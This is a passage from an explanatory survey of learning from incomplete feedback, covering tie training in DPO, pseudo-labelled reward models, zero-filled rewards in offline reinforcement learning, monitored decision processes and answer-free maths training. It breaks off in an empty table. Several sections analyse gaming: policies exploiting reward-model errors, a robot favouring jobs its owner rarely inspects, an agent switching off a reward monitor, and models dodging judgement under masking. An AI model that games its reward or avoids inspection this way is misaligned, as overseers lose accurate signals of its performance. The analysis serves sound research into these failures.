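Ties are more useful when the two responses differ in something that shouldn't affect the score, such as length or flattery. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call these spurious features. They show that DPO generally gives such features some weight if they correlate with winning responses in the training data, and that more data of the same kind doesn't remove that weight.

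Their argument uses a simple model in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. While score differences are small, the weights w settle where

Σw = (2/β)μ

Here μ is the vector of the winner's average lead on each feature, and Σ is the matrix of average squares and products of the feature differences. Suppose the features are quality and length, the squares average 1, the product averages 0.8, and winners lead by 0.5 on average on both. Both weights are then 0.28 in units of 2/β, even if length has no value in itself.

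If winners led by only 0.4 on length, length's correlation with quality would explain their whole lead, and the weight on length would be zero. The weight would also be zero if a Bradley-Terry formula that uses only quality described the raters exactly. The problem therefore arises when length helps predict the winner beyond what the quality features predict.

Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses and picks the "winner" of each at random. These pairs have no quality difference and, on average, add nothing to the winners' lead in length. They only add to the average squared difference in length, so training penalizes a weight on length more heavily. With one tie for every four ordinary preferences and the usual length differences, the weight on length falls from 0.28 to 0.16 and the weight on quality rises to 0.37. If the tied responses differ twice as much in length, the weights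 become 0.07 and 0.44.

In the researchers' own account, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) learned to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Irrelevant details such as the street number and the size of the lobby were almost perfectly correlated with true value in training. The tests kept that correlation, removed it or reversed it:

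| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, little difference in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, large difference in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties trained on more pairs, but both kinds of tie added the same number, so the extra data can't explain the 10-point gap between the two kinds. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25% as the ordinary preferences grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

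Tie training weakens a correlation by changing the dataset, which one reader called close to cheating. The researchers replied that the method takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to know which features are spurious, as long as some tied responses differ in them. The tied responses must really be equally good, though. If careful raters call two answers equal because they missed an error in one, tie training teaches the model to ignore that difference in correctness. The method can reduce a model's reliance on what impresses a hasty judge, but it can't correct mistakes that the most careful available judge also makes.

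Some ties are much more useful for training than others. A tie produces no gradient if the model already gives both responses the same score, and *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that some ties can even increase reliance on spurious features, because the other weights readjust. The paper's simplest selection rule picks the ties on which the current model's scores differ most. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, training with 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

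In these experiments, the researchers made the ties themselves by changing only irrelevant features. The rule could be risky with ties reported by ordinary raters, because a large score difference may reflect a real difference that the rater missed.

### Guessing the missing preferences

Language models can produce unrated pairs of responses in any quantity. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fills in the missing preferences with pseudo-labels. The method trains a reward model on the rated pairs, uses it to guess the winner of each unrated pair, and keeps a guess only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.8. It then retrains on the rated pairs and the kept guesses, treating each kept guess as a certain win, and repeats the process.

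They tested this on about 700,000 pairs with most of the labels hidden, leaving a quarter of the labels for Gemma-2B and a sixteenth for Llama3-8B. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Guessing would get 50%.

| Model | Before training | Rated pairs only | With guessed labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
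| Gemma-2B | 48.3 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 52.0 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |

The guesses recovered about three quarters of the benefit of the hidden labels for the smaller model and almost nine tenths for the larger one. The test was favourable because the unrated pairs came from the same datasets as the rated ones, and the guesses might be worse on a new subject.

A model's average score can rise while particular skills get worse. The researchers retrained a third model, PairRM, which was already a reward model, only on its own guesses. Its average rose from 58.0 to 70.1, mostly because its safety score more than doubled. But its score on the "Chat Hard" questions fell from 53.3 to 43.0, which is worse than random guessing. He et al. attribute a similar drop in Gemma-2B to the ordinary chat questions favouring long answers and the hard ones favouring simple answers.

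A confidence threshold does little to guard against such a bias. A model that overrates length is most confident when one answer is much longer, so the threshold keeps those guesses. Suppose two answers are equally good and the model gives the longer one a 0.9 chance of winning. Self-training records the longer answer as a certain winner, while a rater's tie would have moved the prediction back toward 0.5. A developer who uses guessed preferences should therefore have people check a sample of the confident ones.

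A reward model can also learn from unrated pairs without guessing which response is better. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a language model to write both responses in a pair from the prompt, so that it learns how answers to the same question can vary. The model then learns from rated pairs to name the better response. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method beat a standard reward model of the same type by 5.1 points on RewardBench. Part of the gain comes from label smoothing in the second stage, which the researchers found to be critical.

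### Scores that a dataset never collected

Some reward models give each response several scores instead of one. HelpSteer's raters scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, while PKU-SafeRLHF includes the severity of any harm. A developer who combines the two datasets has no harm score for the HelpSteer responses and no coherence score for the PKU-SafeRLHF responses.

Filling in a missing severity score with zero would mark the response as harmless, which is probably right for most of HelpSteer, but filling in a missing helpfulness score with zero would give the response the worst rating on the scale. Masking the missing scores avoids this problem, and it can work here because the recorded ratings include both high and low values.

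The risk arises when a whole type of request lacks a particular score. If only the safety dataset contains dangerous requests, the coherence output never trains on answers to them, and the severity output never trains on answers to HelpSteer's everyday questions. A policy that maximises the sum of all the scores would then depend on predictions that have not been checked against ratings. Having raters fill in every score for a few hundred responses from each dataset would show how reliable those predictions are.

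## How does an agent learn when it sees only some of its rewards?

Rewards often take a lot of work to produce, so an agent may go through most of its training without seeing any. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The ideal reward would measure how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for hours, but nobody can do that after every clean. The paper calls this problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and one of its authors, Paul Christiano, also described it in a 2016 essay. The agent sees its reward in only a few episodes (attempts at the task), but the developer cares about its performance in all of them.

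In Christiano's account, the agent sees the reward for only some episodes, either at random or when it asks. An agent that ignored the other episodes would learn very slowly. Those episodes still show what each action leads to (for example, that a wet mop leaves streaks), and the aim is to use them to learn almost as fast as if every reward were visible. This problem assumes that the hidden rewards are correct, unlike problems where the reward leaves out something people care about. Language models that train on questions without known answers face a related problem.

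### Zero is not neutral

The effect of replacing a hidden reward with zero depends on the reward scale. Suppose a household robot can do one of three jobs, and its owner inspects some jobs more often than others. The last two columns show the average reward the robot would record if it counted every hidden reward as zero.

| Job | True success rate | Share inspected | Success = 1, failure = 0 | Success = 0, failure = −1 |
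|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Bedroom | 90% | 50% | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Garage | 20% | 5% | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The bedroom is the best choice on either scale, because subtracting 1 from every true reward doesn't change which job is best. But with rewards of 0 and 1, a blank counts as a failure, so the robot chooses the kitchen, where the owner always looks. With rewards of −1 and 0, a blank counts as a success, so the robot chooses the garage, where it usually fails but the owner rarely looks.

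Averaging only the visible rewards would correctly favour the bedroom, as long as the owner's decision to inspect doesn't depend on how the job went. Zero-filling would also be harmless if the owner inspected the same share of every job, since it would shrink all the averages by the same factor. (In tasks of varying length, an offset can matter even when every reward is visible. A reward of −1 per step, for example, encourages the agent to finish early.)

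### When zero-filling works

Despite this bias, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that zero-filling can beat a learned reward model. They first shifted the scale so that zero was the lowest possible reward, which made every blank count as the worst outcome. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't try anything new. It learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed.

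A transition with the wrong reward still shows where an action led. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the discount is 1% per step and an action leads to a state worth 1, the action still gets a value of 0.99 when its missing reward is filled in as 0. A few labelled examples of reaching a goal can therefore give value to a long chain of unlabelled steps leading there.

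In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. With only 10,000 labelled transitions from an expert, it scored 17.2 in the medium maze. Adding a large unlabelled dataset with every reward set to zero raised the score to 82.7, almost the same as the 83.1 it reached with the true rewards. In the large maze, the score rose from 0.7 to 33.1, compared with 50.2 with the true rewards. With a reward model trained on the labelled transitions, the robot scored 0 in both mazes.

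Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent exploits the reward model's mistakes. A policy that maximises predicted reward tends to seek out states whose reward the model overestimates, whereas filling in missing rewards with zero, the lowest reward, can only underestimate them. The advantage of zero-filling may depend on having few labels. On a hopping task with expert labels, zero-filling scored 64.4 and the reward model 51.7 with 10,000 labelled transitions, but the scores were 99.2 and 96.7 with 20,000. In a door-closing task, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with the reward model and only 12% with zero-filling.

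The next table shows how data quality affects scores on the hopping task. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert. Each labelled dataset has 10,000 transitions, and each unlabelled one has about a million. "Expert", "medium" and "random" describe the policy that produced the data.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | Zero-filled | Zero-filled and re-weighted | True rewards for all |
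|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero-filling beat the labelled data alone in five of the seven cases. When the researchers added medium data to expert data, the score fell by 12 points, although they describe this as a case where zero-filling helps. The zeros probably didn't cause the drop, because the score was just as low with the true rewards. The zeros did do harm when the researchers added random data to medium data. The score then fell to 9.9 with zeros but rose to 38.9 with true rewards.

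The amount of unlabelled data matters too. With random labelled data and 10,000 unlabelled expert transitions, an agent trained with zero-filled rewards scored 10.0, while one trained with the true rewards scored 71.9. With a million unlabelled expert transitions, the gap was about six points.

### Why wrong rewards can do little harm

Yu and colleagues explain these results with a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the one that produced the data. Adding zero-filled data lowers the sampling error, which comes from having too few examples, but introduces a reward bias. The bias is proportional to the sum, over all states and actions, of

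(frequency in the data − frequency under the new policy) × (share of rewards missing) × (true reward)

If the same share of rewards is missing everywhere, the sum is the old policy's average reward minus the new policy's, all multiplied by that share. This is negative whenever the new policy is better, so the bias does no harm. Zero-filling also suits long tasks, because the sampling error grows with the square of the task's length, while the bias grows only in proportion to it.

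Useful unlabelled data can matter more than accurate filled-in rewards. In four simulated door and drawer tasks, about 60% of the unlabelled data was successful, so most of the zeros filled in as rewards were wrong. Zero-filling still raised the average success rate from 33% to 56%. When the researchers filtered the unlabelled data so that only 5% was successful, nearly all the zeros were correct, but the agent lost most of the examples that showed how to do the task, and its success rate fell to 21%.

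The re-weighting method in the table keeps an unlabelled transition only if its estimated value is above a cut-off set by the labelled data. This removes much of the unhelpful data, and the remaining data is closer to what the new policy will do. On the hopping task, the method beat plain zero-filling in six of the seven cases and never did worse than training on the labelled data alone. It could not make up for a shortage of data, though, and scored 10.1 with only 10,000 unlabelled expert transitions.

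A later compromise is to predict the missing reward but lower the prediction when the model is unsure. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, use a version of this from 2023:

filled-in reward = max(0, prediction − penalty × uncertainty)

If the predicted reward is 0.8 and the penalty term is 0.1, the filled-in reward is 0.7. If the penalty term is 1.0, the filled-in reward is zero, as in zero-filling.

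### A robot's attempts are not all failures

Developers sometimes have recordings of a task done well but no labels for the robot's own attempts. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to distinguish the recordings from the attempts, and its output serves as the robot's reward. The classifier's training follows the assume-negative rule again, since it counts every attempt as a failure.

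The mistake gets worse as the robot improves. Suppose the classifier trains on 100 successful demonstrations and 100 attempts, of which 30 succeed and look just like demonstrations. Of the 130 successes, 100 are labelled as demonstrations, so the best prediction for a success is 100/130, or about 0.77. Once every attempt succeeds, the best prediction falls to 100/200, or 0.5. In practice, the classifier may also use an irrelevant difference, such as the lighting, to separate attempts from demonstrations, and give every attempt a reward near zero.

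If a reward model is trained only once on labelled examples, a robot can reach new states that the model scores too highly and exploit them.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applies the non-negative estimator of Kiryo and colleagues to both problems. The successful recordings are the known positives, and the robot's attempts are the unlabelled pool. Subtracting the expected successes from the pool avoids punishing good attempts, and regularly adding new attempts lets the model correct scores that are too high. Xu and Denil report large improvements over both approaches.

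The results of Yu and colleagues also suggest that treating unlabelled attempts as failures is risky. They trained two classifiers, VICE and RCE, with unlabelled data as negative examples, then used them to fill in the missing rewards. Both scored 0 in the mazes, and on the door and drawer tasks they succeeded 21.5% and 0.7% of the time. Unlike setting every missing reward to zero, using a classifier can overrate some states as well as underrate others.

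The positive-unlabelled estimator still needs the class prior, which here is the robot's success rate and changes during training. If the developer leaves the prior at 0.3 after the success rate has reached 0.6, the model will score a clear success at only 0.5. The known successes should also be typical of all successes. If the demonstrator always grasps a cup by its handle, the model may underrate a robot that lifts the cup safely by the rim.

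### When the agent can influence what it sees

So far the agent has had no control over which rewards it sees. A robot that learns while it works may have some, for example by cleaning when its owner is home to give feedback. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling study this in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (2024), using monitored Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The monitored version adds a monitor, a second process with its own states and actions, which shows the agent either its true reward or a blank. The monitor can also deduct reward when the agent uses it. The agent aims to maximise the sum of all rewards, including hidden ones, after any such deductions.

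In one example, an agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. It can see a coin's value only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, because the reward counts even if the agent doesn't see it.

The standard way to make an agent explore is optimism, which means giving everything untried a high estimated value. If the agent tries something and the reward is disappointing, the estimate falls and the agent looks elsewhere. In the corridor, this goes wrong:

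1. Both coins start with the same high estimate.
2. The agent knows that the button costs something, so it doesn't press it.
3. It takes the left coin, which is closer, and sees no reward.
4. The estimate for the left coin doesn't change, so the agent goes back to it every time.

The agent has to press the button, which looks wasteful, to discover that the right coin is better. Adding visible rewards elsewhere doesn't solve this. If each empty cell had a visible penalty that grew with its distance from the large coin, the agent would still go to the left coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

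Parisi and colleagues instead direct the agent to the combination of state and action it has tried least often. At step t, the agent compares (log t) / N with a threshold, where N is the number of times it has tried that combination. If the ratio is above the threshold, the agent goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise, it follows its best current policy. The agent eventually presses the button this way. Because log t grows slowly, it spends less and less of its time exploring.

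### Rewards that nobody can ever see

An agent can't learn a reward by exploring if that reward is never visible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see. That could be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, and the agent can't find out which.

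In such cases, they want the agent to be minimax-optimal, which means doing as well as possible assuming that every reward it can never see is the lowest possible. The agent therefore takes the gold. This resembles the zero-filling rule of Yu and colleagues, but it applies only to rewards that are impossible to see. It also fills in the lowest possible reward rather than zero, so shifting the reward scale doesn't change the agent's choice.

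The difficulty is that an agent can't immediately tell "never visible" from "not seen yet". If it assumes the worst too early, it will stop looking. The algorithm from Kazemipour and colleagues, called Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore uses some episodes to look for unseen rewards and the others to earn as much as possible while assuming the worst about them. In the searching episodes, it gets a bonus for trying actions whose reward it has never seen. After n tries without seeing the reward, the largest plausible chance of seeing it on the next try is

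1 − e^(−b/n)

where b sets the level of confidence. With b = 3, or roughly 95% confidence, this is 0.95 after one try, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The bonus shrinks accordingly, and searching episodes also become rarer over time.

The researchers tested this in a small grid with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. Some cells also had a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. A button turned on the monitor, which subtracted 0.2 from the agent's reward at each step. The algorithm learned to turn the monitor off and reach the treasure while avoiding the snake and the hidden penalties. It did so even when the monitor showed a reward only 5% of the time, although learning took much longer. The earlier method from Parisi and colleagues kept visiting the hidden penalties because nothing corrected its random initial guesses about them.

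Across 48 other benchmark tests, the new algorithm did better than the earlier method in 43 and about equally well in five. When the researchers specified in advance how the monitor worked, the algorithm needed 30% fewer steps to learn the grid task. But the grid task favors pessimism, because its hidden rewards were the worst possible. If they had been high, the same policy would have missed them. The earlier method would also eventually have learned to avoid the hidden penalties if its initial estimates had been pessimistic. The new algorithm also counts visits to each state, so it is practical only for small environments.

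### Guessing hidden rewards from similar ones

Assuming the worst about hidden rewards can be too cautious when the situation resembles ones where the agent sees its rewards. A robot that has learned to water plants in one half of a room can reasonably water similar plants in the other half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) tested this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* with a simulated robot on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for overwatering and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

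The monitor showed the robot its rewards only in the left half of the room. The researchers trained a neural network on these rewards and used its predictions everywhere. The robot learned to water the plants about equally well in both halves. The visible rewards alone don't determine the best policy, because watering could have been harmful on the right. The robot succeeded because the rewards were the same in both halves.

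The same method failed when the researchers put cacti in the right half and deducted 1 point each time the robot watered one. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though they looked different, because it never saw the penalty. The minimax rule would have protected the cacti but left the ordinary plants on that side to dry out.

To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and differ for new ones. One version of the method repeatedly draws ten models and improves the policy using the one that scores it lowest. In one test, the robot saw the rewards for ordinary plants and cacti on the left, then encountered unfamiliar plants on the right. With a single reward model, it watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode.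 With the cautious version, it watered that type about a fifth as often and ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often.

These results are encouraging, but the estimate for the unfamiliar plant is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.0 waterings per episode. The single model hardly ever watered the other unfamiliar types, so there was little for caution to improve there. Disagreement between models is only a rough guide to danger, because models trained on the same visible rewards can all make the same mistake.

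### Paying to see a reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that choose at each step whether to observe their reward. An agent's score is its total reward, observed or not, minus a penalty for each observation.

Observing rewards is more worthwhile the longer the agent can use what it learns. Suppose a robot has 100 jobs left, earns 1 point per success, and loses 0.2 points each time it checks a result. It knows that one cleaning method works 60% of the time. A new method works either 90% or 20% of the time, with equal odds. If the robot tries the new method five times and checks every result, it loses 1 point for the checks and about 0.25 points in expected successes. Five results are usually enough to tell which rate is correct. Half the time the new method is better, and the robot gains 0.3 expected points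 on each of the remaining 95 jobs, so the overall expected gain is about 14 points. With only five jobs left, the robot would lose the same amount on the test and gain nothing, because it would have no jobs left on which to use the better method.

A good agent should therefore monitor its rewards early and stop once it has learned enough. In another version of the plant-watering task, Mohammedalamen and Bowling let the robot turn on a monitor at any step to see its reward, with 0.2 deducted each time. With zero-filling, the robot never stopped using the monitor, because watering a dry plant with the monitor off seemed to be worth 0, while watering it with the monitor on was worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. When the robot ignored the steps with hidden rewards instead, it still turned on the monitor whenever it watered a plant. With a learned reward model, it soon stopped using the monitor and kept watering,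 which is the best policy.

### Which rewards to buy

A developer with a fixed dataset and a limited budget must choose which rewards to label. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) looked for the best choices in small simulated tasks, filling in missing rewards with zero or the lowest reward. The most useful labels were on states along good paths and on nearby states from which the agent could recover after a mistake. Penalty states, such as traps, also needed labels early. That makes sense if missing rewards count as zero, because an unlabelled trap then looks harmless. If they counted as the lowest reward, the agent would avoid the trap anyway.

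No simple rule for choosing which states to label worked in every task. In a task where the agent must walk along a cliff without falling off, labelling a random 30% of states gave an average return of −1,275. Choosing the same number from states that the current policy visits gave −93. If the current policy walks off the cliff, the cliff soon gets labelled. Random choice did better in a task with two rooms joined by a narrow passage, probably because the policy rarely reaches the passage. With half the states labelled, random choice gave a return of 0.7, compared with 0.2 for choosing visited states.

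Zhang and colleagues' method prioritizes labelling states where the reward model is uncertain and from which the agent can reach states that currently look valuable. After each label, it updates the reward model and the policy, then chooses the next state to label. The table shows the share of states that needed labels for the agent to reach 95% of the return it got when it could see every reward.

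| Task | Both | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

In the large maze, 0.15% is about 6,000 labels out of four million. A smaller two-room task needed 3.17%. Using uncertainty alone wastes labels on places a good policy would never visit, while using reachability alone relies too heavily on early guesses about which states are valuable.

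These savings may be smaller with human raters. In the experiments, the simulator gave the correct reward for any state on request, whereas people make mistakes and may find it hard to score a single moment out of context. Retraining the policy after every label also takes a lot of computation, so the method is most useful when labels cost much more than computing time.

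## Can a language model train on questions without known answers?

Maths questions are easy to collect, but working out the correct answers can take an expert's time. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, which usually compares a response's final answer with a known one. If nobody has solved the question, or the response stops before it reaches an answer, the verifier can't give a verdict. (A verdict that exists but is wrong is a separate problem.)

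### Scoring responses against each other

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for this training. The policy writes several responses to one question, each response gets a reward, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

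Suppose a model writes eight responses. The verifier accepts three (reward 1), rejects three (reward 0) and has no verdict on two. There are three ways to handle the two blanks:

| Treatment of the blanks | Group mean | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as 0 | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked and left out of the mean | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Masked but kept in the mean as 0 | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |

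The assume-negative rule scores unlabelled responses as 0, which trains the model against them as strongly as against rejected responses. Full masking leaves unlabelled responses out of the training loss.

As with the household robot, a reward of 0 can still affect training. Some developers use +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a group had one accepted response, five rejected ones and two unlabelled ones scored as 0, the mean would be −0.5, and training would make the unlabelled responses more likely because 0 is above the mean.

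### Responses that run out of room

Developers limit how many tokens (word fragments) a response can contain, and a response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer. Scoring it as wrong may penalize sound reasoning for being long. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, masks these responses, which leaves them out of the training update. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, masking raised the score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, from 30% to 36%. *DAPO* still discourages very long responses, because a later step adds a penalty that grows between 16,384 tokens and the limit of 20,480.

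Masking causes a problem because the model can influence which of its responses go unjudged. Let p be the share of responses that finish and a the accuracy of the finished ones. If unfinished responses count as wrong, training accuracy is p × a, and the model can raise it by finishing more often or by answering better. Full masking rewards only a higher a. A model that finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right has an overall accuracy of 30%. If it instead finished 40% and got 60% of those right, full masking would reward the change, even though overall accuracy would fall to 24%.

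Masking the blanks but keeping them in the mean is a compromise. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, the incentive to finish is 1 − p times as strong as under the assume-negative rule, where 1 − p is the share of responses that are unfinished. If 40% of responses are unfinished, the incentive is 40% as strong.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares all three treatments on a 7-billion-parameter model with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens. With full masking, finished responses became more accurate, but a growing share of responses hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell. Keeping the blanks in the mean gave results between those of full masking and no masking. When the researchers tested the models on AIME 2024 with a 32,000-token limit, all three scored about the same, and the one trained without masking wrote shorter responses. The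 final Skywork recipe therefore doesn't mask.

Other tests suggest that the length limit matters. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking helped under short limits, but that training without it worked better in a final stage with 32,000 tokens. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found clear benefits at 8,000 tokens and little benefit for long reasoning. This is probably because many responses cut off at 8,000 tokens would have reached a correct answer, while those still running at 32,000 are more often stuck. In *Part I*, a growing share of the overlong responses repeated themselves without stopping as training went on. This explanation doesn't account for Skywork's results, which showed no benefit even at 8,000 tokens.

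The results for software agents are also mixed. *SWE-Master* (2026) found that masking unfinished runs made the reward fall until training collapsed, although earlier work on a system called DeepSWE had recommended masking for stability. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to its model's earlier fine-tuning and to harder data. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, uses the compromise of keeping masked runs in the group mean. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) masks only a proportion of the overlong responses and never those that end in repetition. For coding models, this was more stable and gave a higher final score than masking all overlong responses or none.

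Masking also fails when there are too many blanks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run where many good responses hit the limit. Masking discarded most of each batch, which left too few judged responses in each group to differ from one another, so learning stalled. Raising the limit let the good responses finish and solved the problem. That seems the right first step in general, because it replaces blanks with real verdicts.

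### Letting the majority decide

A longer limit doesn't help if nobody knows the answer. The simplest alternative is to use the most common answer in the group of responses as a pseudo-label. Responses that agree with it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

Suppose five of eight responses say 12 and three give the correct answer, 15. Rewarding the majority answer gives each wrong response an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one −1.29. The next group may then contain six or seven votes for 12. Once all eight agree, every advantage is zero, and training on this question can no longer correct the mistake. If 15 had been the majority answer, the same process would have made the model more reliable.

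In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on maths questions in this way. Performance rose at first and then fell sharply. The accuracy of the majority answers was already declining before the fall. When they masked the questions where the majority was wrong, training stayed stable. This is good evidence that wrong majorities cause the collapse, but masking isn't a remedy, because finding the wrong majorities requires the correct answers.

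Majority-vote training can still help before it collapses. On six maths benchmarks, it gave the three models 58% to 70% of the improvement they got from training with the correct answer to every question. These scores probably come from the best point in each run, which a developer without answers couldn't easily identify. Some of the improvement may not reflect better maths. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the 1.7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that problems such as badly formatted answers lowered its score.

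### Choosing which majorities to trust

Semi-supervised RLVR adds some questions with known answers. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses these questions to help decide which majority votes to trust. In each pass through the data, it records the share of correct responses to each labelled question and the share of responses to each unlabelled question that agree with the majority answer. After a first phase on labelled questions only, it trains on the unlabelled questions whose records are most similar to the average record for labelled questions.

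Similarity here is the cosine between two records, which compares their shape and ignores their overall size. If the labelled average rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, an unlabelled question with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 has a similarity of 0.99, and one that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 has a similarity of 0.71. Agreement on a wrong answer can also rise from 0.3 to 0.6, so high similarity does not guarantee that an answer is correct. Even so, Yang and colleagues report that higher similarity is associated with better performance on the unlabelled questions.

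They tested TraPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows average accuracy on maths benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training questions | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
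| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 | 57.3 |

The researchers claim that TraPO beats full supervision on all benchmarks with 10% of the labels. Its averages were higher, but it scored lower than full supervision on two competition sets, AIME 2024 (24.3 against 25.1) and AMC (60.0 against 62.0). The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the 4,000 labelled questions alone gave 91% of the maths improvement from all 45,000. The unlabelled questions only had to supply the last 2.4 points.

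*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2026) uses the model's internal activations instead. It records the activations at the end of each response to a labelled question and learns how correct and incorrect responses differ. It then accepts a majority vote if the responses behind it look like correct ones and the dissenting responses look like incorrect ones. In the paper's test, GeoMin picked out 88.5% of the unlabelled questions with a correct majority, compared with 12.3% for TraPO. GeoMin's selections were also right more often (89.5% against 81.8%).

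With Qwen3-8B-Base and 10% of the labels, GeoMin averaged 47.9% on maths, compared with 46.7% for full supervision and 43.8% for TraPO. On other subjects, it scored 69.5%, compared with 70.0% for full supervision. But the unlabelled questions seem to explain only part of this result, because GeoMin also gives triple weight to labelled questions where correct and incorrect responses look alike internally. Without the stage that uses unlabelled questions, its maths score fell by 1.7 points to about 46.2%, still close to full supervision. A fairer comparison would give the fully supervised model the same extra weighting.

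Both claims to match full supervision come from the methods' own developers. In the *GeoMin* experiments, TraPO scored 2.9 points below full supervision and only 0.6 points above majority voting with the same labels. This retest isn't independent either, because several people worked on both papers.

### Choosing which answers to buy

Wang and colleagues let the developer choose which answers to pay for during training. They measure how much a correct answer would help by the distance between the advantages computed from the majority vote and the true advantages. In the example with five votes for 12 and three for the correct answer, 15, every advantage changes sign and the distance is 5.7. If all eight responses were wrong, the true advantages would all be zero and the distance would be 2.8. A correct answer is therefore more valuable when some of the model's responses are right but outvoted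 than when all of them are wrong.

The true distance can't be known before buying the answer, so the paper's method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to estimate it. The first predicts whether the majority answer is right. CARE trains on the majority answers rated most likely to be right, giving less weight to the less certain ones. For the remaining questions, the second classifier predicts how much the true answer would change the advantages. CARE buys answers where the predicted change is largest and masks the other questions.

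The table gives average accuracy on the six maths benchmarks when the developer buys answers to 20% of the questions. "Random" means buying answers to a random 20% of the questions and using majority votes for the rest.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote only | Random | CARE | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
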